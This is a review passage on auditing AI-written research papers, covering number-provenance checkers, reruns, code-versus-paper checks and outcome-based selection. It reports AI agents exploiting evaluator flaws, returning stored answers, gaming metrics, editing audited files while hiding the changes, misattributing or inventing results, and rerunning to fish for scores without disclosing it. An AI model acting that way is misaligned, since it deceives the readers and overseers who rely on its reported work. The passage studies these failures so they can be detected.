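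Neither tool can establish which run a number came from. If the agent in the worked example reports method A's best run, 84, as the mean over five seeds, the number passes GRIM because five whole numbers can average 84. Any p-value calculated from the wrong mean will also pass statcheck, because the two agree. According to *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), these tools are not designed for papers in which a language model can make up whole tables. A model that can invent a mean can also calculate the matching p-value. Brown and Heathers treat too good a match as a possible warning sign. If test statistics follow exactly from impossible means, somebody may have typed the means into an online calculator.

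### Real numbers in the wrong place

An AI agent's files contain what these tools lack, namely the output of the runs. For *Beyond fabrication*, annotators used the files to trace 256 numbers by hand, from 18 of the papers in the benchmark. They gave each number one of four labels:

- **Traceable** (158 numbers): a result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes.
- **Wrong source** (47): the value occurs in the files, but only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic.
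- **Not found** (6): nothing in the available files supports the value.
- **Not a claim** (45): the number is a setting, such as a threshold, or the program extracted it by mistake.

This leaves 211 reported results, of which 53 were unsupported. Of those 53, 47 (89%) had a wrong source. The team had deliberately sampled many numbers that its automatic checker had approved, so it also weighted each labeled number by how many similar numbers it represents. The weighted share is 81%.

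Some of the wrong-source numbers are serious errors. One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of how close a quantum state is to the intended one) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's value. Another gave 0.045 as its proposed model's error, but in the files that number is a standard deviation from a different ablation run. Other papers presented a single seed's result as the average over three seeds, or an absolute error as a relative one. None of these would look odd to a reader, because the values are plausible and the agent did compute them.

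*ScientistOne* (2026) reran the final programs of several research agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared the scores with those in the papers. One of the agents, The AI Scientist-v2, had selected a program that scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, which came from one of its ablation runs. The model that writes the paper receives summaries from all four stages of the search, so it has many real numbers to choose from. In four of the seven papers whose scores failed this test, the model had taken the score from another run. The wrong score was usually more flattering, but in one case it was lower than the right one.

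However, the split between 47 and 6 is weaker evidence against fabrication than it looks. An agent's files can contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. The team measured this by changing each of 1,351 numbers from the papers by seven units in the last decimal place. About 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would still have had a match.

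Chance probably doesn't explain most of the matches. If we ignore large dumps of raw data, only 72% of the false numbers still match something, compared with 48 of the 53 unsupported ones (91%). The annotators found only a few matches in wholly unrelated places. In one, a "1.57" for the overhead of a quantum circuit matched a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Misattribution therefore seems to be the more common error in these papers, but some of the 47 may be inventions that happened to match, so the 81% is approximate.

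Some of the six "not found" numbers are quoted from earlier papers, and others appear to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, so they aren't necessarily fabricated.

### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Labeling numbers by hand is slow, so the team also wrote a program to do part of the work. It takes the paper's source text and the folder of files the agent left behind. It doesn't use a language model, so the same files always give the same verdicts.

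The program first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts, labels and years, so it can't catch a paper that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine. It also skips numbers with only one significant digit because they match too many things. For each remaining number, the program stores the surrounding 160 characters of text as context or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

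The program then indexes the numbers in the result files and logs. Each of these evidence entries also has a context, which is either the file path and the number's labels or the log line where the number appears. Code, notes and the paper itself don't count as evidence, because a number in the agent's own prose doesn't show that an experiment produced it. An early version mistakenly indexed a text copy of the paper, so it could have confirmed a number by finding it in the same paper. The team noticed this while labeling the first sample and fixed it. The program also excludes bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because summary figures rarely come from there.

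**Matching the value.** An entry matches a claim if it rounds to the same number at the precision used in the paper. For a claim with d decimal places, the condition is

|entry − claim| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages the program also tries the entry multiplied by 100, so that 0.0804 in a file matches 8.04% in the paper.

**Comparing the words.** Many entries may match, so the program scores each by how many words its context has in common with the claim's context:

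score = shared words / (√(all different words in the two contexts) × √(words in the claim's context))

Suppose the claim's context has six words and the entry's has four, with two in common. Together they have eight different words, so the score is 2 / (√8 × √6) ≈ 0.29. If the claim came from a 20-word sentence that still shared only two words with the entry's context, the score would be 2 / (√22 × √20) ≈ 0.10. The program keeps the best score among all the matching entries outside bulk data.

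**Testing for coincidence.** When a file contains hundreds of similar results with similar labels, a wrong number can easily get a good score. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, false values that are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the claim in its last decimal place. It then calculates a p-value from how the real number ranks among them:

p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / (1 + number of decoys)

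If the claim scores higher than all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy scores at least as high as the claim, p is 2/11, or about 0.18.

The strict version of the checker, which the team recommends, then gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is *certified* if its score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so it has to beat every decoy. It is *untraced* if no entry outside bulk data matches its value. Any other claim is *unattributed*, meaning a matching value exists but the checker can't tie it to the right result.

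Two claims from the labeled sample show the difference. One paper reports that the "half-chain entropy", a quantity from quantum physics, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It differs from the claim by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005, and its label shares several words with the sentence. It scores 0.38, higher than any of the decoys, which are numbers from 0.8739 to 0.8759, so the program certifies the claim. The human label was "traceable".

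Another paper reports that an encoder, a network that compresses its input, obtains 0.1000. This value matches 24 entries, so a program that only searched for the number would accept it. But the best match is a configuration setting for a training run, and its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the verdict is "unattributed". The annotators also concluded that the number had the wrong source. With a threshold of 0.10, the claim would have passed this part of the test.

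### How often the checker is right

Searching for the value alone is almost useless because it accepts most unsupported numbers (87% in one sample and 95% in the other) as well as every traceable one.

The strict checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those 85 to be traceable, a precision of 92%. Without the comparison of words, precision would be 77%. The decoys add nothing further on the labeled numbers, since very few of those seem to be outright inventions, but they help the program reject values that no run produced. They reduce the share of deliberately false numbers it certifies from about 19% to 1.3%.

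The checker certifies only 23% of the results in a paper, after weighting, and finds only about a third of the traceable ones. Users can relax the thresholds to find about half, but precision then falls by about seven points.

The annotators could trace 80 of the 126 labeled results that the checker did not certify. Anyone who read "not certified" as "false" would therefore have wrongly rejected those 80 to catch the 46 unsupported ones. It is more sensible to accept the results the checker certifies and treat the rest as unchecked.

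The team examined 37 of the traceable numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many other words. In six cases, the decoys did equally well, as happens in dense grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry had the best score, most often a line from a log or an entry with a vague label.

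Most of these failures come from having to search for the source afterwards. *ScientistOne* instead makes the agent attach the source log line to each number as it writes, and 627 of 639 numbers in its papers matched their line. But the 5% tolerance for a match is generous. If method A's mean were 82.0 in the log, a paper that reported 84 would pass.

### How far to trust the labels

The 92% is based on 85 certifications, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. The team set the strict thresholds before anyone labeled a number, so it did not tune them to the labels. It then drew a further sample from eight previously unused papers, and the checker was right on 27 of its 29 certifications. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, so the interval is 77% to 99%, and numbers from the same paper may well be right or wrong together.

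Two members of the research team assigned the labels. For each number, they saw the passage in the paper and the three best-matching entries, and they could open other files, but they did not see the checker's verdict. One annotator labeled every number, and the other, who had taken no part in the earlier labeling, independently labeled 48 numbers from the second sample.

The two annotators agree closely on those 48 partly because the first annotator changed four labels after a consistency review, done with the help of an AI assistant, found that they broke the written rules. The changes raised the kappa from 0.75 to 0.89. They were probably right, since the second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases. Still, nobody outside the team has labeled these numbers.

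The labels in the first sample may understate misattribution somewhat, since the relabeling trial moved numbers only toward "wrong source".

All the papers also come from one benchmark in the computational sciences, where agents were told to keep logs and wrote their papers in a machine-readable format. The checker would need changes to handle results stored in a database or a binary file, and the mix of errors could differ elsewhere.

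### An AI verifier on the same numbers

A language model might do better than a formula that counts words. The team gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same material the annotators had seen (the labeling guide, the passage and the three best-matching entries) and asked it for one of the four labels. The table compares the methods on the 129 labeled results that the team had not used for tuning. Of these, 94 were traceable.

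| Method | Accepted | Traceable among them | Precision | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value only | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The AI verifier finds nearly all the traceable numbers, and its approvals are as reliable as the checker's. It looks like the better tool for estimating how many of a paper's numbers can be traced to a run.

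Claude's weakness is accepting numbers attributed to the wrong source. Across all 211 results, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, and the checker accepted 7. All 19 had a wrong source, and Claude accepted none of the six that the annotators couldn't find. This makes sense because a wrong-source number comes with an entry that has the right value and often a plausible label, and noticing that the label refers to a standard deviation or to the baseline takes some care. The checker accepted fewer unsupported numbers partly because it accepts about half as many numbers of any kind.

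The exact words in a label seem to matter for this task. The team also tried replacing the word count with sentence embeddings, which compare texts by meaning. At about the same precision on the tuning data, that version certified only 21 of the 129 results. A mean and a standard deviation of the same quantity have very similar descriptions, and one abbreviation in a file may be the only difference between them.

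When the checker and Claude both accept a number, they are right in 51 of 52 cases. When only Claude accepts it, Claude is right in 40 of 50. The program can therefore settle the numbers on which they agree, and a person can use Claude's answers to decide which of the others to check first.

Claude couldn't open the files and relied on the three entries that the checker's search had found. An AI judge that can open the files and run code might do better. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade agents that try to reproduce published results. The judge traces each reported number to the execution that produced it and, where the record is unclear, recalculates the metric from the saved outputs. Its verdicts on whether an agent had reproduced a result matched human graders' verdicts with an F1 of 0.82. That score is for whole runs, so it doesn't show how well the judge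 would catch a single misplaced number in a long paper.

### The checker and the judge disagree about Claude Opus 5.5

The team ran the strict checker on 99 of the 135 papers, covering 14,577 numbers in total. The other 36 had result files that were too large or, in a few cases, no suitable numbers. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in a paper by GPT-6-Astra and 63% in one by GPT-5.6-Sol. For each of the other seven agents, the average was between 8% and 17%.

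Claude Opus 5.5 is among those seven, with 14%, even though the benchmark's AI judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. *Beyond fabrication* suggests this may be because the judge's rubric has only two or three items per paper on whether numbers trace to their source, so the judge checks mainly headline results. Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and be much less careful with the rest.

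This would be an important finding about AI judges, but the evidence for it is weak. The finding depends on the checker identifying traceable numbers equally well whichever agent wrote the paper. In the labeled sample, the checker found 50% of the traceable numbers in GPT-5.6-Sol's papers and 49% in those of all the other agents combined. But the rate can hardly have been the same for GPT-6-Astra. If the checker certified 76% of that agent's numbers and 92% of those certifications were correct, it must have found at least 70% of the traceable ones.

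Some papers seem easier for the program to check than others. The four GPT-6-Astra papers it could check had about 28 suitable numbers each, while those by Opus 5.5 had about 150. The word score tends to fall short in sentences full of numbers. Finding 99% of the values in the Opus 5.5 papers somewhere in its files doesn't help much, because most false numbers also appear there.

The team read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable values in crowded sentences, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing that appeared in no file. Fourteen numbers are too few to show which kind is more common. The team treats its explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would take a larger hand-labeled sample from the Opus 5.5 papers.

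## Comparing the paper with its code and rerunning the result

A reported number can match the log exactly and still not support the paper's claim. The code may implement a different method from the one in the paper, which a checker can look for by reading the two side by side. The program may also have got its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. Rerunning it on a trusted evaluator exposes some of these cases, but not all.

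### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip. The agent translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into kernels for NVIDIA chips. It then tried many variations, building on the fastest ones that passed a correctness test. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times, with a median of 1.34 times across 250 tasks.

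Outsiders tried and failed to verify the speedups Sakana AI reported. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the company's correction and apology. The agent had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness test, along with other loopholes in the tasks. Sakana AI knew about the risk, because it had already caught the agent reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those results, but it still missed these cases. Checking the speedups against the logs would probably not have exposed the problem, because the evaluation did produce them.

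In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the agent on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the field's standard benchmark. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. In some of those tasks, the correct output hardly varies from one test to the next, so a kernel can skip much of the work and still pass. Some kernels showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

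Better models have not removed the problem. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 59 KernelBench tasks. In one setup, GPT-5.2 averaged a speedup of 5.34 times without integrity checks and 2.85 times with them. It often returned a stored answer instead of computing one, which the weaker models rarely managed. One check calculates the shortest running time the chip physically allows and flags any kernel that beats it by more than 10%. Most cheating kernels weren't that fast, so an AI judge that read the code had to catch them. Telling the agent not to cheat was no substitute for these checks, since with GPT-5-mini cheating fell in two setups and rose in two others.

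### Five research agents under audit

For *ScientistOne*, a team at Google Cloud applied both kinds of check to complete papers. Five research agents each wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud providers, for a total of 75 papers. Each problem comes with an official evaluator that scores a submitted program, which makes a rerun far easier than in most research. The audit has four checks:

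1. A language model extracts the main score from the paper, and the auditors compare it with the score they get by rerunning the submitted program on the official evaluator.
2. An AI judge reads the program, the evaluator and the task rules, and looks for violations such as code that games the scoring formula. It does this five times, and three verdicts out of five decide.
3. Software looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
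4. An AI judge reads the method section beside the code, again several times with a majority vote. The paper may leave out details, but it fails if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

The first check has to allow for noise, because some evaluators give a slightly different score each time. The auditors therefore run the evaluator five times and calculate the mean s̄ and the standard deviation σ. A paper passes if its score differs from the mean by no more than

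max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|)

Suppose the five scores average 200 with a standard deviation of 1. Three standard deviations are 3 points, or 1.5%, so a reported score from 197 to 203 passes. If every rerun gave exactly 200, the 1% minimum would apply and the range would be 198 to 202. The auditors excluded one problem from this check because its score depends on running time, which differs between machines. That leaves 12 papers per agent.

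| Agent | Score reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

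DeepScientist best shows why the first check isn't enough. Nearly all its scores reproduced, but two thirds of its papers described something other than the code. One described a 27-generation search driven by a language model, but the program was a fixed load-balancing procedure. AutoResearchClaw did even worse, apparently because the stage that writes the paper has no access to how the program works. It makes up a method from descriptions of the experiments. One of its papers reported a score of 3,311 for a scheduler with three named innovations, none of which were in the code. That score was about 3% above the rerun average, just outside the tolerance.

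A rerun can fail for reasons other than a false number. Five of AutoResearchClaw's fifteen programs crashed because helper files were missing from the submission. DeepScientist's one failure came from a real error in the paper, which treated a cost as if higher were better and so presented the worst result as the best.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the score is legitimate, either. One of the five problems is to rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier processing. The official evaluator checks the number of rows and characters but not whether each value is still in its own column. Programs from three agents, including ScientistOne, raised their scores by moving values between columns. DeepScientist's program passed the score check because rerunning the same evaluator reproduced the inflated score.

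The second check is supposed to catch this, but the AI judge flagged DeepScientist's program in only two of five readings and ScientistOne's in one, so both count as clean in the table. Flawed evaluators are common enough that this matters. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that current models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 agent tasks. Longer searches also seem to find more loopholes. On the table problem, the share of ScientistOne's candidate programs that gamed the metric rose from almost none with a budget of 100 evaluations to about half with 200 and 70% with 500, though the team tried each budget only once.

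### The auditors' own system

The team that ran this audit also built ScientistOne, which came first or tied for first on every check. The team designed ScientistOne around the standard that the audit applies, and had to adapt the other four agents to problems they were not made for. The team discloses all this and describes the adaptations in detail.

Adaptation hurt The AI Scientist-v2 more than the other agents. The auditors put the official evaluator into its starting code, and in all ten papers with rule violations, the violations included calling that evaluator to tune programs. The auditors also submitted the highest-scoring program from each search, while the paper described one that a language model had picked, and these were different programs in all 15 runs. *ScientistOne* therefore advises readers not to compare this agent with the others on task rules or method, but stands by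 the score results. Those results also call for some caution, because a paper about one program wouldn't be expected to report another program's score.

People reviewed every failure from the first three checks and removed the false alarms, but they reviewed only a sample of the method verdicts. The auditors did not measure how many problems the checks missed, but the column trick shows that they missed some.

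Only ScientistOne records a source for each number, so the audit reports a provenance rate for it alone, 98.1%. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, such as treating the "80GB" in a chip's description as a result, and the team found at most four real mismatches. But the agent runs the same verifier on its drafts and corrects what it flags before releasing the paper, so a high rate was to be expected. (A later section covers systems that record evidence during the research.)

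### How many mismatches a model finds by reading

Every method verdict in that audit depends on a language model's ability to notice when a paper and its code disagree. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured this ability on papers by human authors. They collected 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, using programmers' posted complaints about the code and researchers' reports of trying to reproduce results. In one, the paper describes scaling and shifting a network's internal values by two learned amounts, but the code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1. They left out ordinary bugs and differences in settings that a user can change. To add cases and cover more fields, they had GPT-5 alter the code of other papers, creating 543 artificial mismatches.

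Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and had to list the discrepancies between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial ones, but it had created them, so that figure probably overstates its ability.

Models were best at detecting when the code lacks a step the paper describes, and worst at detecting when the code contains an important step the paper omits. The second task is understandably harder, since a paper can serve as a checklist for the code, while code contains many details that no paper would include. Undisclosed steps matter because they may be the real cause of gains that the paper attributes to something else. Performance also fell as the paper and code got longer.

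To count false alarms, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked three models' reports on 20 papers. They then combined the confirmed mismatches with those already known, for a total of 129.

| Model | Confirmed | False alarms | Precision | Share of the 129 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 9 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 3 | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 31 | 69.9% | 55.8% |

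The first two models are usually right when they report a mismatch, but they miss about half. The share they catch is probably even lower in practice, because the pool can't include mismatches that nobody has found. Most of GPT-5's false alarms came from ambiguous papers or wrong assumptions about what a software library does. The small open model often misread the code, for example when a variable had a different name in the paper.

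So a flag from a good model is worth checking, but the absence of flags is only weak evidence that a paper matches its code. In Lee and colleagues' audit, the judge found mismatches in 90 of the 135 papers. That judge was a newer model and could also consult the logs, but if it too tends to miss mismatches, 90 is an undercount.

### Running the code as part of the review

A reviewer that runs the code can notice things that are hard to see by reading it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents such a reviewer, MechEvalAgent, built on Claude Code. They tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behavior. An AI agent repeated known research in ten of the projects and worked on an open question in another ten. Human researchers did the remaining ten.

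MechEvalAgent fills in a checklist of yes-or-no items. It compares the plan, the code and the conclusions, and then reruns the experiments. The agent that does the rerun can't see the original report, so it can't copy the expected results. A separate agent then compares its findings with the original ones. MechEvalAgent also tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. It runs the whole process three times, and an item fails if it fails in any run.

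In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer missed this. In another project, the agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the part of the network it had identified retained −4.2% of the original performance.

Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and reported 51 others. The number of those 51 that are real is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. MechEvalAgent's precision could be anywhere from 57% (67 of 118), if none are real, to 100%, if all are. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests its precision is toward the upper end of that range. But some of the disagreements were about how to read the checklist, such as whether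 repeated code counts as redundant. Counting an item as failed if it fails on any one of three attempts also makes false alarms more likely. Each project had only one human reviewer, and all three reviewers were authors of the study.

In one of the 20 failures that only humans found, the report gave +0.13 as an average over a whole set of tasks, when it came from the translation task alone.

Agreement with the experts was above 80% with the full system and about 45% when the reviewer couldn't run the code or saw only the report. Some of that gap arose because the restricted versions tended to mark items they couldn't check as failed. The comparison is still good evidence that running the code helps, but it doesn't show that running the code doubles a reviewer's ability to find errors.

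MechEvalAgent also needed supervision. In early trials it sometimes edited the project's files to make an item pass, despite instructions not to. When told to rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some functions or changed its copy without reporting the change. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. Anyone who uses an agent as an auditor needs similar safeguards, because rerunning altered code doesn't test the original.

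### An auditor with out-of-date knowledge

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025 for research done largely by AI, published code audits of its submissions. The conference's *Paper Submissions* page describes each as the result of "an agentic audit" and lists it beside the review scores. Claude Code wrote one of them, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), on 14 October. The report wrongly states that four model names in the submitted code, "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", do not exist.

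All four existed. Lange and colleagues had used three of them in the revised kernel paper a month earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August. The audit gives its information "as of January 2025" but is dated nine months later, so the auditor was presumably relying on its training data. It rated the problem critical, speculated about private infrastructure, and advised reviewers to ask whether the names were typos. It gave the submission an overall rating of high risk. That rating might have been the same without the mistake, because the audit had other objections, including that the results weren't in the submitted files.

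A majority vote would not have helped much, because repeated runs of the same model share the same outdated knowledge. Looking up the names in OpenAI's current documentation would have resolved the question. Such errors are likely to recur in audits of AI research, which often uses models newer than the auditor's training data.

### What a rerun can't settle

Rerunning a result takes little time or computing when the result is a short program with an official evaluator. When the result took days of training on expensive chips, rerunning it costs about as much as the original experiment. The projects in the interpretability reviews came with their code. People took an average of 2.2 hours to review each one, and MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour for agents' projects and about an hour for human ones. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, by contrast, an agent had to find the data and code of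 published biomedical papers and rebuild the software environment. It reproduced 20 of 33 computational papers. The other 13 aren't necessarily wrong. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reproduce social science results, and traced failures both to the agents' own errors and to papers that left out necessary details.

Randomness makes even a rerun that takes little compute hard to interpret. With the same random seed, method A's best run in the worked example should score 84 again, which confirms that the run was real but not that it was typical. New seeds are more informative, but the checker then has to allow for noise. Based on each method's runs, the three-standard-deviation rule accepts any score within 4.7 points of 82.0 for method A and within 3.4 points of 81.4 for the baseline. Scores of 84 and 80 both pass, so the false claim of a four-point gain would pass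 too, even though the average gain is 0.6. A checker can avoid this by testing the difference between the methods instead of each score separately.

Repeating the agent's whole search produces more variation than rerunning its final program. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the best GPT-5-mini setup averaged a speedup of 1.56 times at first and 1.22 times in a repeat with slightly different instructions. The setups ranked in the same order both times, so the repeat would support a claim about which setup is best but not one about the exact speedup.

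A faithful rerun also repeats every flaw in the experiment's design. Rerunning the experiment from the workshop paper with a 57% overlap between training and test data would produce the same distorted scores. To find such flaws, a checker needs a test that the original experiment didn't include, preferably one with a known answer. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a bug in scientific software that earlier tests of agreement had missed. Researchers found it only by running the software on thousands of synthetic datasets for which they knew the correct results. A checker could test Method A in a similar way by corrupting some of the training labels and counting how many of them the filter removes. If the agent has set the threshold so that the filter never acts, the count will be zero, even if the rerun reproduces the reported accuracy.

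## Results selected after the outcomes were known

A rerun can confirm the score of the program an agent submitted, but it can't show how many other programs the agent tried first. If the agent tried twenty and reported only the best, every number in the paper may be real and the method may match the code, but the conclusion that the method beats its baseline can still be wrong. The best score may have been luck, and the other nineteen results might have shown that.

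### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose an agent tries k variants of a method that are all equally good, so their scores differ only by random noise with standard deviation s. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best score over the average has an exact formula. For the best score to lie x standard deviations above the average, one variant must score x and the other k − 1 must score lower. Averaging x over all the ways this can happen gives

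expected lead = s × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x.

| Variants tried (k) | Expected lead of the best over the average | Chance of at least one false "significant" result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16s | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87s | 64% |

The last column is the chance (1 − 0.95ᵏ) that at least one of k independent comparisons is significant at the 5% level when there is no real effect.

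In the worked example, single runs of method A had a variance of 2.5, so s is about 1.58 points. If the agent tries twenty equally good versions of A and runs each once, the best should score about 3.0 points above the average. Running five seeds per version reduces s to 0.71 and the expected lead to 1.3 points, still about twice the 0.6-point gain of A over B. The paper could truthfully report a mean over five seeds with a standard error and still show a gain that doesn't exist, because the usual standard error is calculated as if the agent had tried only one version.

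Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score is a sensible way to find a good one. But it is a mistake to use the winning score as the estimate of that variant's quality, because the selection biases it upward. The bias is smaller when the variants' scores rise and fall together, as they partly do when every variant is tested on the same images.

If the score used to select a result is flawed, a longer search can make the result worse. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared programs for finding patterns in DNA on a small synthetic test and on a larger benchmark. Agents had written each program in a single attempt. In one pool, picking the top scorer on the small test from a larger number of programs led to a lower benchmark score, because the search converged on a program that did well only on the small test. In a pool without such programs, picking from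 a larger number raised the benchmark score until the gains leveled off.

### Four suspected pitfalls, tested separately

Luo and colleagues tested whether research agents select results in this way, along with three related faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training and reporting only flattering metrics. Language models may have seen ordinary benchmarks in training, so the researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. The row is labeled by whether it satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. A program has to learn the rule from labeled rows. The agents were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, both running on models that are now old.

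For the benchmark test, the team made twenty datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled the list for every run. Each agent saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, and had to pick four. Agent Laboratory's choices didn't depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list, which would happen by chance about once in 4,800 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the team left out the previous scores. This biases the evidence toward easy problems, but it isn't selection by outcome, because the agent chose before running anything.

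To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly still gets the flipped examples wrong, so without leakage its score should not be much above 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist-v2's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%, but these were among the runs in which the agent used made-up or partial data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that The AI Scientist-v2 or Agent Laboratory had trained on the test set. The test can miss small leaks, because a weak method could gain a little from leaked data and still score below those limits. Some of the methods were weak, with five of Agent Laboratory's 20 scoring about 50%, no better than guessing.

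For the metrics test, the team defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colors. Corrupting the labels of rows with many shapes lowers the first measure more, and corrupting the labels of rows with many colors lowers the second more. An agent that reports only its better results would switch measures depending on which labels were corrupted. Neither system showed that pattern, and their choices seem arbitrary rather than self-serving. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where it gave the lower score. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used measures such as F1 instead.

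The fourth test did find a bias, in the step where a language model picks which experiment to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selector that ignores test results would make the same choices after the reversal. The table shows how often each system picked each experiment, out of 200 choices per column.

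| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced the choice in both systems, and much more strongly in The AI Scientist-v2. A sound procedure would make the choice before anyone looked at the test scores, although the inverted scores are odd, and a careful person might also hesitate over a program that does well in training and fails on the test set. The experiment doesn't measure how much the bias inflates the results of a typical paper, which depends on the number of candidates and the noise. In a separate test by the team, an AI judge detected such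 faults far better when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper.

### Rerunning until the score improves

Newer agents can produce the same bias without any built-in selection step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. The test compared their gains with the gain from a technique in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

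When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. In the transcripts, both recognized that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, while Sol did not mention its reruns in its own write-up.

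Little of the gain was left after Owen and Bye excluded this kind of improvement. Fable 5's method had none left. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when they counted just the part within the task's scope and compared methods at similar training times. Sol's method was slow, so part of that drop comes from the training-time comparison rather than from selection. Two agents and one reference technique are too few to show how common the practice is.

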